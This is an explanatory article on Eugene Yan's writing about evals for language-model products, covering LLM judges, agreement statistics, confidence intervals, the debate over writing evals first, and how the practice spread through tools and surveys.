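# Eugene Yan's influence on evaluation culture among AI engineers

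## Eugene Yan and the kinds of test called evals

Eugene Yan is a machine learning engineer and writer who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Yan's blog covers how to build products with machine learning, and since 2023 much of it has dealt with evals, which are repeatable tests that score an AI system's outputs against stated criteria. Yan writes about evals mainly for AI engineers, who are software engineers that build products on existing language models (systems such as Claude or GPT that generate text) and usually do not train models themselves.

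The blog dates from 2020. Amazon Science's *Eugene Yan and the Art of Writing about Science*, a profile from Yan's years at Amazon, noted that people in machine learning knew Yan best for writing. The posts are of practical use to engineers because Yan works through research papers and other companies' accounts of their systems, then adds lessons from systems Yan has had to keep running. One early post is about finding out after launch that maintenance was the hard part. According to Yan's *README*, a sort of user manual to its author, most of the writing is meant to share something interesting or "the tribal knowledge accumulated over years". The newsletter has more than 11,800 readers.

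Yan studied psychology and business in Singapore and came to machine learning indirectly. An older copy of Yan's About page lists two years as an investment analyst at Singapore's trade ministry, starting in 2011, and two as a data scientist at IBM. In 2015 Yan joined Lazada, an online retailer that Alibaba bought the following year, and rose to vice president of data science. Yan then led data science at uCare.ai, a health startup, working on disease detection and the cost of care. In 2020 Yan moved to Amazon to work on book recommendations, search, and later features that used language models to summarise, translate and answer questions. Yan's home page now gives the title Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic and describes the work as helping to build "safe, reliable AI systems that scale".

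Yan almost certainly joined Anthropic in 2026, the year given by AI Engineer's *Eugene Yan*, a speaker page from a conference series where Yan often talks. An unsigned profile, YesPress' *Eugene Yan*, gives 2025. Yan's *2025 Year in Review* reports a promotion to Principal Applied Scientist and mentions "increased official scope at work" when setting goals for 2026, but doesn't mention a new employer. Yan wrote it in the third week after jaw surgery in late November, so a move in 2025 would have to fit into the last two weeks or so of December. YesPress also puts the promotion in 2023, when the conference page for Yan's talk *Building Blocks for LLM Systems & Products* (2023) still listed Yan as a Senior Applied Scientist, one level lower. The page for a 2026 talk, Yan's *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, describes Yan as an Anthropic employee who had worked with security teams for several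 months, so the move probably came early in the year.

### One assistant, four kinds of check

AI engineers use the word "eval" loosely, and an example helps separate its meanings. Suppose an online shop adds an assistant that reads a customer's order record and writes a short summary, such as "two lamps, paid on Tuesday, arriving on Friday." The shop pays an AI company for access to a language model instead of training its own, and gives the model the order record and some instructions (the prompt).

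A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. MMLU, a well-known one, has 57 tasks in subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The shop can learn from a high MMLU score that the model knows some US history, but not whether the summaries give the right delivery date. Yan wrote in *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products* in July 2023 that MMLU makes little sense as a test of a product "unless your LLM system is studying for a school exam".

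Even for comparing models, a benchmark can be less reliable than it seems. Yan described three versions of MMLU that scored the same multiple-choice question differently. The original compared only the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. The version in the HELM test suite took the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), even if it was none of those letters. The version from the research group EleutherAI used the probability of each answer's letter and full text together. The same model could get significantly different scores from different versions, and the ranking of models could change too.

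A product eval tests one application on its own task, with its own data and its own failures. For the shop that might mean a few hundred real orders, the assistant's summary of each, and a pass or fail on one question: does every item, price and date in the summary match the record? The team runs it again whenever somebody edits the prompt or swaps the model. (The recipe in Yan's *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, from November 2025, is to label some data, align an automated grader with the labels, and rerun the tests on every change.)

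A guardrail checks each live output while the customer is waiting. According to the newsletter Product Growth, a guardrail sits in the critical path, where it can block the output, force a retry or fall back to something safer, while background monitoring only detects that quality has slipped. The shop's guardrail could be a few lines of code that compare the order number in the summary with the one in the record and make the model try again if they differ. Yan's 2023 post also covers guardrails that check the format of an output, screen it for offensive language, compare it with its source, or turn away a hostile request before it reaches the model.

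The same check can often serve as both an eval and a guardrail. O'Reilly's *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs*, a 2024 guide that Yan wrote with five co-authors, describes reference-free evals and guardrails as interchangeable in one of its headings. A reference-free check doesn't need an ideal answer for comparison. A guardrail can hardly rely on one, since nobody has written the ideal summary of an order that came in a minute ago. In 2025, Yan uses "guardrail metrics" in a different sense, to mean eval scores that a product must reach before release. These metrics can hold back a launch, but they don't affect individual outputs on their way to customers.

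A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or would cause serious harm, including under pressure or when used by someone who intends harm. The "safety checks" in Yan's 2023 post cover smaller problems, such as bad language in an output. A safety evaluation of the shop's model might test whether it could find a security weakness in the order system and copy every customer's address, given the right tools and an attacker's instructions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses finding security weaknesses in software as its example of a capability to test, because a sudden jump in attackers' skill could leave critical systems more fragile.

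Testers who ask that question want to know the most a model can do. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tells them to use the best-performing version of the model and its surrounding software, then sort the remaining failures by the extent to which better preparation could remove them. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a tool for building tests in which AI agents pursue cybersecurity objectives on their own. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* (June 2026) surveys tests of this kind, up to one in which the model has to steal data from a network of 50 machines. Reading order summaries would not show whether a model can do that, even if every summary passed.

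### Grading the summaries

Having people grade the summaries is slow and expensive, so a team can use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Yan calls this an "LLM-evaluator". The shop's judge would receive an order record, a summary and the criterion, and return "pass" or "fail".

In 2023 Yan collected early evidence on how reliable such judges were. In one study GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. But judges also favoured the answer they saw first, longer answers, and their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Those models are now long out of date, but Yan's general point has held up better. He argued that human grades are noisy while a judge's errors are more systematic, so a team can correct for some of them. For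 instance, a team can counter the preference for the first answer by showing the judge the same pair twice, in swapped order, and recording a tie if the verdict changes.

Two numbers measure how well a judge does. Say the shop has 200 summaries, and careful human readers have found errors in 50 of them. The judge flags 60 summaries, and 40 of those contain errors.

- Recall is the share of real failures that the judge catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. Ten bad summaries got through.
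- Precision is the share of the judge's alarms that are real failures: 40 of 60, or about 67%. Twenty good summaries drew a false alarm.

A stricter prompt usually raises recall and lowers precision. For a product eval, Yan prioritizes recall on failures, followed by decent precision, because failures make users lose trust in the product. This tradeoff is harder to accept in a guardrail, where every false alarm delays a correct summary that a customer is waiting for.

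### Impressions, and tests that expect one answer

Before evals were common, a team with an assistant like this one would have typed in a few orders, read the responses, and launched if they looked right. Engineers call this a vibe check, and experienced people relied on it too. In March 2024 the software developer Simon Willison admitted in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* that he knew vibe checks were no longer enough but had lacked a thorough guide to the alternative. He had just found one by Hamel Husain, who was also one of Yan's co-authors on the 2024 guide. In an example of how vibe checks fail from Khan, who writes the newsletter AI Product Playbook, a team tests the common cases by hand and finds no problems, but after launch many customers contact support because their trips to San Francisco have become trips to San Diego.

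In 2023, Yan still saw some use for the vibe check. His "Patterns" post warns that a team without evals is "flying blind" or has to read outputs by eye after every change, but it also allows that human impressions are sometimes the best eval available. It quotes Jonathan Frankle of the AI company MosaicML, whose team kept a set of prompts, including a request for games that would suit a 3-year-old and a 7-year-old, and watched how the answers changed as a model trained. This resembles an eval because the prompts stay the same from one reading to the next, but it lacks a written criterion and a score. Yan's *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, from April 2025, mentions "casual vibe checks" only as something that measurement should replace.

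Software engineers already had a better method than reading outputs by eye. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a function with a fixed input and fails unless it returns the expected result. Product Talk's *AI Evals*, a guide for product teams, uses simple addition to show why this is a problem for language models. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, a model might return 5 the first time and 4 the second. A unit test passes only if the answer is right every time, whereas an eval measures how often it is right. Subramaniam (2025), in *Emerging Patterns in Building GenAI Products*, likewise gives evals a central role because the systems are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs.

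The other problem is that a summary has no single right wording. Older automatic metrics were an attempt to get around this by counting shared words. ROUGE, in its simplest form, divides the number of words that an output shares with a reference text by the number of words in the reference. Suppose the shop's reference is "Your two lamps arrive on Friday". The correct output "Expect both lights this Friday" shares one word of six and scores 0.17, while the wrong output "Your two lamps arrive on Monday" scores 0.83. In his 2023 post, Yan points out that a good reply can share no words with the reference, and reports that such metrics correlate poorly with human judgement.

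Unit tests are still useful for checking that an order number exists or that the output is in a format other software can read. The 2024 guide recommends writing a few such tests from real inputs and outputs.

### What Yan carried over from machine learning

People who train models had long faced a version of this problem. Nobody writes the rules inside a trained model, so nobody can check them line by line. Engineers usually hold out part of the data from training and test the model on that part, because a model can memorise its training examples and look perfect on them.

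Yan was writing about this well before language models became products. Yan's *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, from September 2020, starts from a distinction the engineer Jeremy Jordan had drawn two weeks earlier between software tests, which check logic that someone wrote, and machine learning tests, which check logic that a model learned. To show the difference, Yan built a small model that predicts which *Titanic* passengers survived, using a table of about 900 of them.

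Some of the tests run before training and check for obvious mistakes, such as a probability outside the range 0 to 1 or a passenger who appears in both the training data and the test data. Others are behavioural tests, which check what the trained model has learned. The model gave one woman in first class a survival probability of 1.0. Changing her surname should not affect the prediction, and it didn't. Changing her sex to male should lower the probability, and it fell to 0.56; moving her to third class lowered it to 0. Finally, the model must predict correctly for more than 82% of held-out passengers. Yan credited the behavioural tests to a research paper on the CheckList method.

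These tests would work for the order assistant with little change. Changing the customer's name should not change the list of items, and adding a lamp should raise the total. Yan's experience with brittle tests also applies. In *Writing Robust Tests for Data & Machine Learning Pipelines*, also from before ChatGPT, Yan asks why some tests keep breaking when the new code is correct. An exact-match test has the same problem when it fails a well-worded summary.

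"Patterns", the July 2023 post, brought this background to engineers who were building on models trained by others. The 66-minute read covers seven patterns: evals, retrieval (finding relevant documents and giving them to the model), fine-tuning, caching, guardrails, interfaces that cope with errors, and user feedback. Yan wrote that solid evals "should be the starting point for any LLM-based system or product". He advised teams to collect examples from their own task, use them to guide the choice of prompt and model, and rerun them after each update, a routine Yan called "Eval Driven Development".

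Parts of the post are now dated, such as its preference for fine-tuning small open models like Falcon-7B. The advice on evals was already old when Yan gave it. In the April 2025 post, Yan compares the routine with building models against validation and test sets, and remarks that machine learning teams "have practiced this for decades". The advice was new mostly to people who had never trained a model and so had never needed a held-out set. In notes for the 2023 talk, *Building Blocks for LLM Systems*, Yan recalls starting the patterns post as a way to think more clearly, and says the community seemed to like it. In the talk, Yan cut the seven patterns to four and treated evals as the foundation of the rest, because without them a team that rewrites a prompt or adds retrieval cannot tell whether the product got better.

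## How Yan's method for testing an AI product works

Yan wrote down the method in November 2025 (label outputs, tune a judge, and rerun the tests on every change) after explaining it many times. Much of the detailed advice comes from Yan's experience of what goes wrong.

### Labelling the outputs

The team starts with a spreadsheet. For the online shop's assistant, each row would hold an order record, the summary, and a label for whether the summary matches the record.

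Yan uses pass/fail labels for objective criteria like this one. For a subjective criterion, such as which of two summaries is more concise, people compare two outputs and pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparisons don't suit every criterion, because the better of two summaries can still give the wrong delivery date. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators* (2024), a survey of about two dozen papers, makes this point and describes a study in which comparisons generally brought LLM judges closer to human ratings but did little for factual consistency. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people on factual consistency was 0.47 with comparisons and 0.46 without, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 0.45 with comparisons and 0.49 without.

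Yan avoids 1-to-5 scores. People disagree about whether an output is a 3 or a 4 even with a detailed rubric, and a judge will struggle with any scale that people can't apply consistently. Managers sometimes ask for the finer scale so they can move the pass mark later. In Yan's experience "exactly zero of them actually do this", and they end up asking which pass mark to use.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide that Yan did not write, recommends partial credit instead of only pass or fail, since a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. To capture such differences, Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals, suggest splitting the scale into several pass/fail checks in their FAQ, *AI Evals: Everything You Need to Know*. The shop could check the items,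 the price and the date separately. A summary with only the date wrong would then pass more checks than one with everything wrong, without anyone having to decide what a 3 means.

Yan asks for more than 200 labels, including at least 50 to 100 failures. If only five of 200 labels were failures, a judge that passed every summary would agree with the labels 97.5% of the time while missing every failure. Yan's survey includes a less extreme case from research, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised over 95% of the accurate summaries but only 30–60% of the inaccurate ones.

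A decent product fails less than a quarter of the time, so the team has to look for failures. Yan suggests running the same task on a smaller, weaker model, which makes mistakes without being told to. Yan calls these failures "organic" and prefers them to the popular alternative of asking a strong model to write bad outputs on purpose. Invented defects tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle, and a judge tuned on them may miss the messier errors that customers see. The survey includes some evidence for this. When OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code, the inserted bugs were generally more severe and harder to catch than natural ones.

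Failures from real use are better than a weak model's failures, because a weak model may make different mistakes from the strong model in the product. Once a judge is precise enough, Yan also runs it on unlabelled outputs to find likely failures for people to label. Husain and Shankar warn that this kind of search favours problems the judge can already recognise, and they include some randomly chosen outputs in every batch.

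### Tuning the judge

Yan tunes the judge on 75% of the labelled outputs and holds out the other 25% for testing. To tune it, he rewrites its prompt, reads the cases where its verdicts differ from the labels, and tries again. He needs the held-out set because a prompt can overfit its examples, just as a trained model can.

In Yan's method, each judge evaluates one criterion. Yan has never seen a "God Evaluator", a single prompt that grades five to ten qualities at once, work well. When its grades differ from people's, it is hard to tell which quality caused the disagreement. Anthropic's guide also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion. The team can combine the judges' verdicts with a simple rule, such as passing an output only if it passes every check.

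When a model compares two outputs, Yan swaps both their order and their labels ("control" and "treatment") so that neither order nor label can sway the verdict. Early judges could be strongly biased towards one position. In one study that Yan surveyed, GPT-3.5 favoured one position 50% of the time and Claude-v1 70% of the time.

Yan checks a finished judge on recall, precision and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Some managers ask for at least 90% accuracy, and Yan replies that people rarely reach that. Yan often sees kappas as low as 0.2 to 0.3 between human graders, and says that tired graders can miss half the defects. These figures come from Yan's own work and won't hold everywhere. In one study Yan surveyed, which used short trivia answers, kappa was 0.97 between human graders and 0.84 between those graders and the best judge.

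If human labels are as noisy as Yan describes, they are a poor standard for testing the judge. A team can't use its graders' labels to show that the judge catches more defects than the graders do. It needs more carefully made labels, perhaps from an expert who works slowly and rechecks disagreements.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and not Yan's. The shop has labelled 200 summaries, 60 of them as failures. It tunes the judge on 150 and holds out the other 50, which include 15 failures. The judge catches 12 of those 15 and wrongly flags three good summaries.

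| | Human label: fail | Human label: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | 12 | 3 |
| Judge: pass | 3 | 32 |

Recall is 12 of 15 and so is precision, so both are 80%. The judge and the people agree on 44 of the 50 summaries, or 0.88, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each side fails 30% of the summaries. Two graders who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say "fail" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "pass" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), for a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the actual improvement over chance, divided by the largest possible improvement:

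kappa = (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.30 / 0.42 = 0.71

Yan would call this excellent, since the recipe uses that label for anything above 0.7. It calls 0.4 to 0.6 "substantial", which is generous compared with the common scale by Landis and Koch, where 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61. Yan's own 2024 survey also used "moderate". Such labels have little basis in any case. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the Landis and Koch scale, acknowledges that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

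A bigger problem is that the shop has tested recall on only 15 failures. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 55% to 93%, so the judge might miss anywhere from one in fourteen failures to nearly half. In their FAQ, Husain and Shankar recommend holding out more of the labels, 40–45%, with 30 to 50 failures among them if possible. With 50 held-out failures and the same 80% recall, the interval would narrow to about 67–89%. Holding out more labels leaves fewer examples for tuning, but that looks worthwhile because a person rewriting a prompt can learn a lot from a few dozen disagreements.

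### Running the tests on every change

The eval harness is code that runs all the judges on a set of outputs and collects the scores. Yan connects it to the code that generates the outputs, so that an engineer can switch models by changing one line and have the results after lunch. He describes a team that spent about four weeks on labels, judges and a harness while its managers worried about the delay. In the next two weeks, the team ran dozens of experiments and got to a working product, and it ran a few hundred more over the following months. There was no similar team without a harness to compare it with, but people probably couldn't have graded that many experiments by hand.

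Yan illustrates how many outputs each run needs with a product that must have a defect rate below 5%. If 3% of 200 outputs are defective, the 95% confidence interval is 3% ± 2.4%, and its upper end of 5.4% is above the limit. If 3% of 400 outputs are defective, the interval narrows to 3% ± 1.7%, and Yan concludes that the product meets the requirement because the upper end, 4.7%, is below 5%.

This conclusion depends on the choice of formula. Yan's figures match the textbook one, which takes the observed rate p and the number of outputs n and gives p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works well for large samples and rates near 50%, but it is less reliable here because 3% of 400 outputs is only 12 defects. The formula also calculates the interval's width as if the observed rate were the true rate. If a sample has no defects, the width is therefore zero, which would imply that the product never fails,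 even if the sample had only ten outputs.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated evals where they knew the true rate. With 100 examples, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with smaller samples. The researchers recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result.

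For 12 defects in 400 outputs, the Wilson interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so Yan's example product narrowly fails the requirement. It would pass with 11 defects in 400 outputs or 15 in 500, either of which puts the upper end at about 4.9%. A team that cares only about the upper limit could defend using a one-sided 95% bound, which is about 4.7% and passes, but it should choose its rule before it sees the result.

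### When the judge does the counting

Yan's confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which outputs were sampled, and assumes that every verdict is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge's mistakes distort the measured rate, and the effect is large when failures are rare.

If 3% of the shop's live summaries are bad, a sample of 400 would contain 12 bad summaries and 388 good ones. The judge from the worked example would catch about 10 of the bad ones. It would also flag about 33 good ones, because it wrongly flagged 3 of the 35 good summaries in the test. The shop would measure a defect rate of about 11%, and fewer than one in four of the flagged summaries would be bad. Precision was 80% in the test only because the shop's labelled set had a much larger share of bad summaries.

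A correction from 1978, which Lee and colleagues adapt to LLM judges, undoes this on average. Written in terms of defects, it is:

true defect rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the shop, this is (10.7% − 8.6%) / (80% − 8.6%), or about 3%. But the shop has estimated the judge's recall and false-alarm rate from just 50 summaries. Lee and colleagues' formula includes that uncertainty and gives an interval from 0% to about 14%. Running the judge on thousands more summaries would hardly narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small set of human labels. Having someone read the 43 flagged summaries and throw out the false alarms would be more useful.

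Judge errors matter less when a team only wants to know which of two versions is better. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both, the measured difference is smaller than the real one (about 71% of it for the shop's judge) but on average still favors the better version. The comparison is less reliable if the judge treats the versions differently, for instance by favoring long answers when one version writes longer ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

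In Arawjo's simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), higher kappas on pass/fail data reduced the number of false findings but never eliminated them. Arawjo recommends correcting every estimate and comparison with a random sample of at least 15 human labels, and preferably many more. People already label outputs in Yan's method, so this would be a modest addition, as long as the team picks some of those outputs at random.

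### Can the evals come first?

The recipe works on outputs that already exist. In April 2025, Yan had argued for starting eval-driven development, the routine from the 2023 post, earlier: "First, write some evals; then, build systems that pass those evals." Before building a feature, the team writes evals that define success, then tests a baseline, perhaps a simple prompt, for later versions to beat. Yan says this makes progress measurable from the start.

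Three months later, Husain and Shankar (2025) took up the same question in *Should I practice eval-driven development?* They answered "Generally no", and the current version of their FAQ still says so. They argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways but a language model can fail in endlessly many, so a team that writes tests in advance will spend effort on problems that never occur. That effort is significant, since they estimate that an LLM judge needs over 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. They make an exception for constraints that a team knows from the start, such as never mentioning competitors.

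They recommend error analysis instead, which means reading real outputs and sorting the failures into types before choosing what to measure. Someone who knows the users reads at least 30 records of the product in use and writes a free-form note on whatever looks wrong, then groups the notes into types and counts them. For the shop, "says Friday, record says Saturday" and "no arrival date" might both go under delivery dates. The reader continues until new records show no new types of failure, usually after 100 or more. An AI agent can help find similar cases after the first 30, but not before, because its guesses could bias the reader.

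A deeper objection to writing evals first is that people may not know their own criteria until they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence. It presents EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one, either as code or as a judge prompt. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades.

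The researchers recruited nine people through a Twitter post, all of whom had built language-model products for a company. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The default task was to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities and describe each in a sentence.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. The researchers called this "criteria drift". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

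Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria" before people have judged outputs, but a study of nine volunteers can't establish that. The volunteers were working on somebody else's task, with no users to answer to, and might have had firmer views about their own products. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to what the model did, but no session was long enough to check. The study does show that experienced engineers can change their standards within 40 minutes on a simple task, which is enough to make a fixed list of criteria risky. It isn't independent support for the FAQ, though, because Shankar co-wrote both.

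Yan summarises the study in his 2024 survey and agrees that reading outputs helps people improve their criteria. In his April 2025 post, he also tells teams to begin by looking at the data and finding where the system fails, though a few paragraphs later he tells them to write evals first. His November recipe starts with labelling outputs against criteria that the team apparently already has. A team that follows it should expect some of its early labels to reflect standards it has since dropped, and should regrade those before tuning a judge on them.

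Error analysis resolves most of the disagreement. A team with a new idea can build the crudest working version, run it on realistic inputs, read about 100 outputs, and write evals for the failures it finds. It can then test every change, as Yan recommends. Anthropic's guide takes a similar approach, endorsing eval-driven development by name but suggesting that teams start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures.

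People still disagree about how many tests to write before there are any outputs to read. Anthropic's guide gives a good reason to write some early, which is that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how to handle an unusual case, and writing the test makes them notice. Some requirements are also clear from the start, such as never showing one customer another customer's address, and a breach of that rule could easily be too rare to appear in the first 100 outputs. For tone, level of detail and most other matters of quality, Husain and Shankar have the stronger case, and a judge written in advance will probably need rewriting once people have read the product's outputs.

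## How the practice spread among AI engineers

Yan had a large audience among engineers before there were many language-model products to test. Much of it came through *applied-ml*, a reading list Yan started on GitHub in July 2020, which links to papers and blog posts in which companies describe their machine learning systems. Yan writes in the introduction that the list is for people who are working out how to do their own project and want to see how other organisations framed the problem, what worked, and what results they got.

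GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. An archived copy of Yan's GitHub profile shows 19,700 stars for his applied-ml list in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. By 1 November 2026 the list had 30,800, according to Star History's *eugeneyan/applied-ml*, so nearly two-thirds of its stars are older than ChatGPT. The list grew much faster early on, gaining about 1,000 stars a month between February 2021, when Yan's profile showed 7,900, and November 2021. Since May 2024, when the software index Ecosyste.ms counted 25,991, it has gained about 160 a month.

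Little of the reading list seems to be about evaluation. Its first headings run from data quality and feature stores to regression and forecasting, and none of its 14 topic tags mentions testing. The November 2021 copy of Yan's profile also lists a small repository of example tests for machine learning code, which is much closer to what Yan teaches now. It had 96 stars, while the reading list had 16,800. Engineers evidently wanted to know how other companies did things and thought Yan was a good guide. That reputation probably helped when Yan began writing about evals, but the stars don't show whether the people who gave them test anything.

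### Two posts in March 2024

Husain's "Your AI Product Needs Evals", the guide that Willison had been looking for, came out on 29 March 2024. Yan published a survey of evals for particular tasks around the same time. The two posts have little in common apart from their subject.

Husain describes Lucy, an assistant that the software company Rechat built for estate agents. Changes to the prompt improved Lucy quickly at first, but progress stalled because fixing one failure kept causing another. Husain and Rechat got past this with three levels of testing. Short code checks run on every change, people and LLM judges grade outputs on a regular schedule, and experiments on real users follow major changes. One code check makes sure Lucy never shows a user the long internal ID of a customer record. Rechat has hundreds of these checks and adds more as new failures turn up.

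Yan's documented role in Husain's post is small. Husain thanks five reviewers, including Yan and Shankar, and draws the method from consulting work. Willison's praise is decent evidence that the post reached working engineers, but Husain deserves the credit for that.

In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, Yan complains that most off-the-shelf evals barely correlate with how well an application does its job. The rest of the post suggests replacements for common tasks such as classification, summarisation and translation. For checking facts in a summary, Yan recommends a small model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. Given an order record and a summary with the wrong delivery date, it should report a contradiction. Such a model is close to useless on a new task without further training. Yan's model scored 0.56 on a public set of news summaries, where 0.5 is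 random guessing and 1 is perfect, and extra training on open data raised the score to 0.85.

The documentation for vitals, an evals package for the programming language R, quotes Yan's complaint about off-the-shelf evals from this post to explain why a product needs its own evals (tidyverse's *Writing evals*).

Yan considered LLM judges for summaries but left them out of the list of evaluation methods as "unreliable and/or impractical". Within seven months, Yan had built an app for making LLM judges.

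### Six authors and a group chat

In between, Yan wrote a guide with Husain, Shankar, Bryan Bischof, Charles Frye and Jason Liu. The six had been complaining about language models on Twitter and in blog posts, and had started a group chat. *Lessons From A Year Building With LLMs*, a talk that Bischof, Frye and colleagues gave at a conference in June 2024, recounts that they then realised they were all about to write the same blog post. O'Reilly published the guide in three parts.

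The acknowledgements in *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs* describe who did what. Yan led the work of combining everyone's material, did most of the editing, and contributed "a large proportion of the lessons". Bischof had the original idea and arranged the guide into tactics, operations and strategy. Frye wrote about costs and cut the text from 40 pages to 30, while Husain and Liu brought lessons from their clients. The six thank Shankar for "reminding us of the importance of evals". Yan therefore deserves much of the credit for the guide's existence and shape, but less for its emphasis on evals.

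The guide advises even teams that are just getting started to build evals and to read real inputs and outputs every day, which all six authors say they do for several hours a week. One of its examples shows why a team should rerun its tests when it changes models. When the company Voiceflow moved to a newer version of GPT-3.5, its performance at working out what users wanted fell by 10%. In another example, three rounds of revising an LLM judge's prompt raised its agreement with people from 68% to 94%.

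The guide also warns about tests that become targets. AI companies had put great effort into a test in which a model must find one odd sentence in a very long document, and some models were nearly perfect at it. On a more realistic version made from doctor-patient conversations, recall was about 80% for the patient's medication and 30% for a planted sentence about pizza toppings.

Willison linked to *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part I)* in May 2024 and picked out its advice to have a judge compare two outputs instead of scoring one. Yan and his five co-authors say that they heard from venture capitalists, toolmakers and contributors to the Postgres database, and that the response got them invited to give the keynote. The invitation is real, but the rest is their own account of their success.

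In the talk, Husain described a popular diagram of what an AI engineer needs to know, which covered agents, tooling and infrastructure but left out evals and data. Some people had taken it literally and concluded that they could ignore both. Husain argued that skill at evals belonged at the core of the job. He and Liu had found that engineers could become good at evals with four to six weeks of deliberate practice.

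Yan and Shankar then compared two ways to automate grading. According to AI Engineer's write-up of the talk, Shankar presented the LLM judge as the easy place to start, since it needs only a prompt and a few examples. Yan worried that such judges were hard to make precise and suggested training a smaller model on a few hundred to a few thousand examples. He said a judge that reasons before it answers takes five to eight seconds, while the small model takes about ten milliseconds. They settled on starting with a judge and considering a trained model once the product had proved itself.

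### AlignEval and LangSmith

Yan released AlignEval, a free web app, in October 2024. A user uploads a spreadsheet of inputs and outputs and marks each output pass or fail. The user must label at least 20 outputs before writing a short criterion, running a judge and seeing its recall, precision and kappa against the labels. At 50 labels, the app unlocks an optimiser, which tries different versions of the judge on half the labelled data and tests the best one on the other half. In Yan's demonstration, a score that combines recall and precision started at 0.571, rose to 0.722 on the first half and was 0.727 on the second. With 50 labels, each half has only 25 outputs, and Yan warns that the two scores can differ a lot.

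In *AlignEval*, Yan explains that the lock is meant to make people look at data before they write criteria. He quotes Shankar's paper on criteria drift in support, and thanks Shankar and Husain for discussions and feedback on early demos. He attributes the design to about a year of experiments, including dead ends, so it would be an overstatement to say that Shankar converted him to LLM judges. But the method that engineers now associate with Yan plainly owes something to the people he worked with.

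In July 2025 LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, added a feature called Align Evals to LangSmith, its testing and monitoring platform. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) credits Yan by name, saying that Yan's article on building LLM judges "inspired" the feature. VentureBeat's *LangChain's Align Evals closes the evaluator trust gap with prompt-level calibration* described a closer link, reporting that LangChain had based the feature on a "paper" by Yan. LangChain's announcement doesn't mention using any of Yan's code, although Yan's post now describes AlignEval as "integrated with LangSmith".

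LangSmith's "alignment score" is the best evidence that Yan's work changed a tool other engineers use. A user grades a set of examples by hand and writes a judge prompt, and the score measures how closely the judge's grades match the user's. The screen shows both sets of grades side by side and can list the disagreements first. Yan reads these cases when tuning a judge.

LangChain changed the order of Yan's steps, though. Its instructions start with choosing criteria, then picking examples and grading them. Someone who follows these steps will get a judge that agrees with the team's grades, but may never find out that the team was grading by the wrong criteria.

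Husain and Shankar have probably done more of the direct teaching than Yan. They run a course, "AI Evals for Engineers and PMs," and have written a book on the subject. Yan wrote neither, but he advertised the course to his readers, with a 35% discount code, in notices on the AlignEval post and the March 2024 survey.

### How many teams run evals

Three recent surveys cover how people who build with language models check the results. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* collected 1,340 responses in late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is a research study of deployed AI agents that combines a survey with case studies. The most recent is an annual survey of AI engineers with 1,048 respondents. Yaron (2026) presented it in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, at the conference where the six had spoken two years before.

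| | LangChain | *Measuring Agents in Production* | Yaron |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check outputs | 60% of those running evals | 74% | 61% |
| LLM judge | 53% of those running evals | 52% | 41% |
| Rules or code tests | – | 42% | 36% |
| Fixed test set | 52% | – | 27% |
| No evals, or no formal process | 30% | – | 11% |

The figures are closer than they look. About 70% of LangChain's respondents ran some kind of eval, so roughly 38% of all the organisations used judges, close to Yaron's 41%. The gap in the last row probably comes from the wording. Someone who reads a few outputs before each launch might tell LangChain that they don't run evals, but could tick "manual review / vibe checks" in Yaron's survey.

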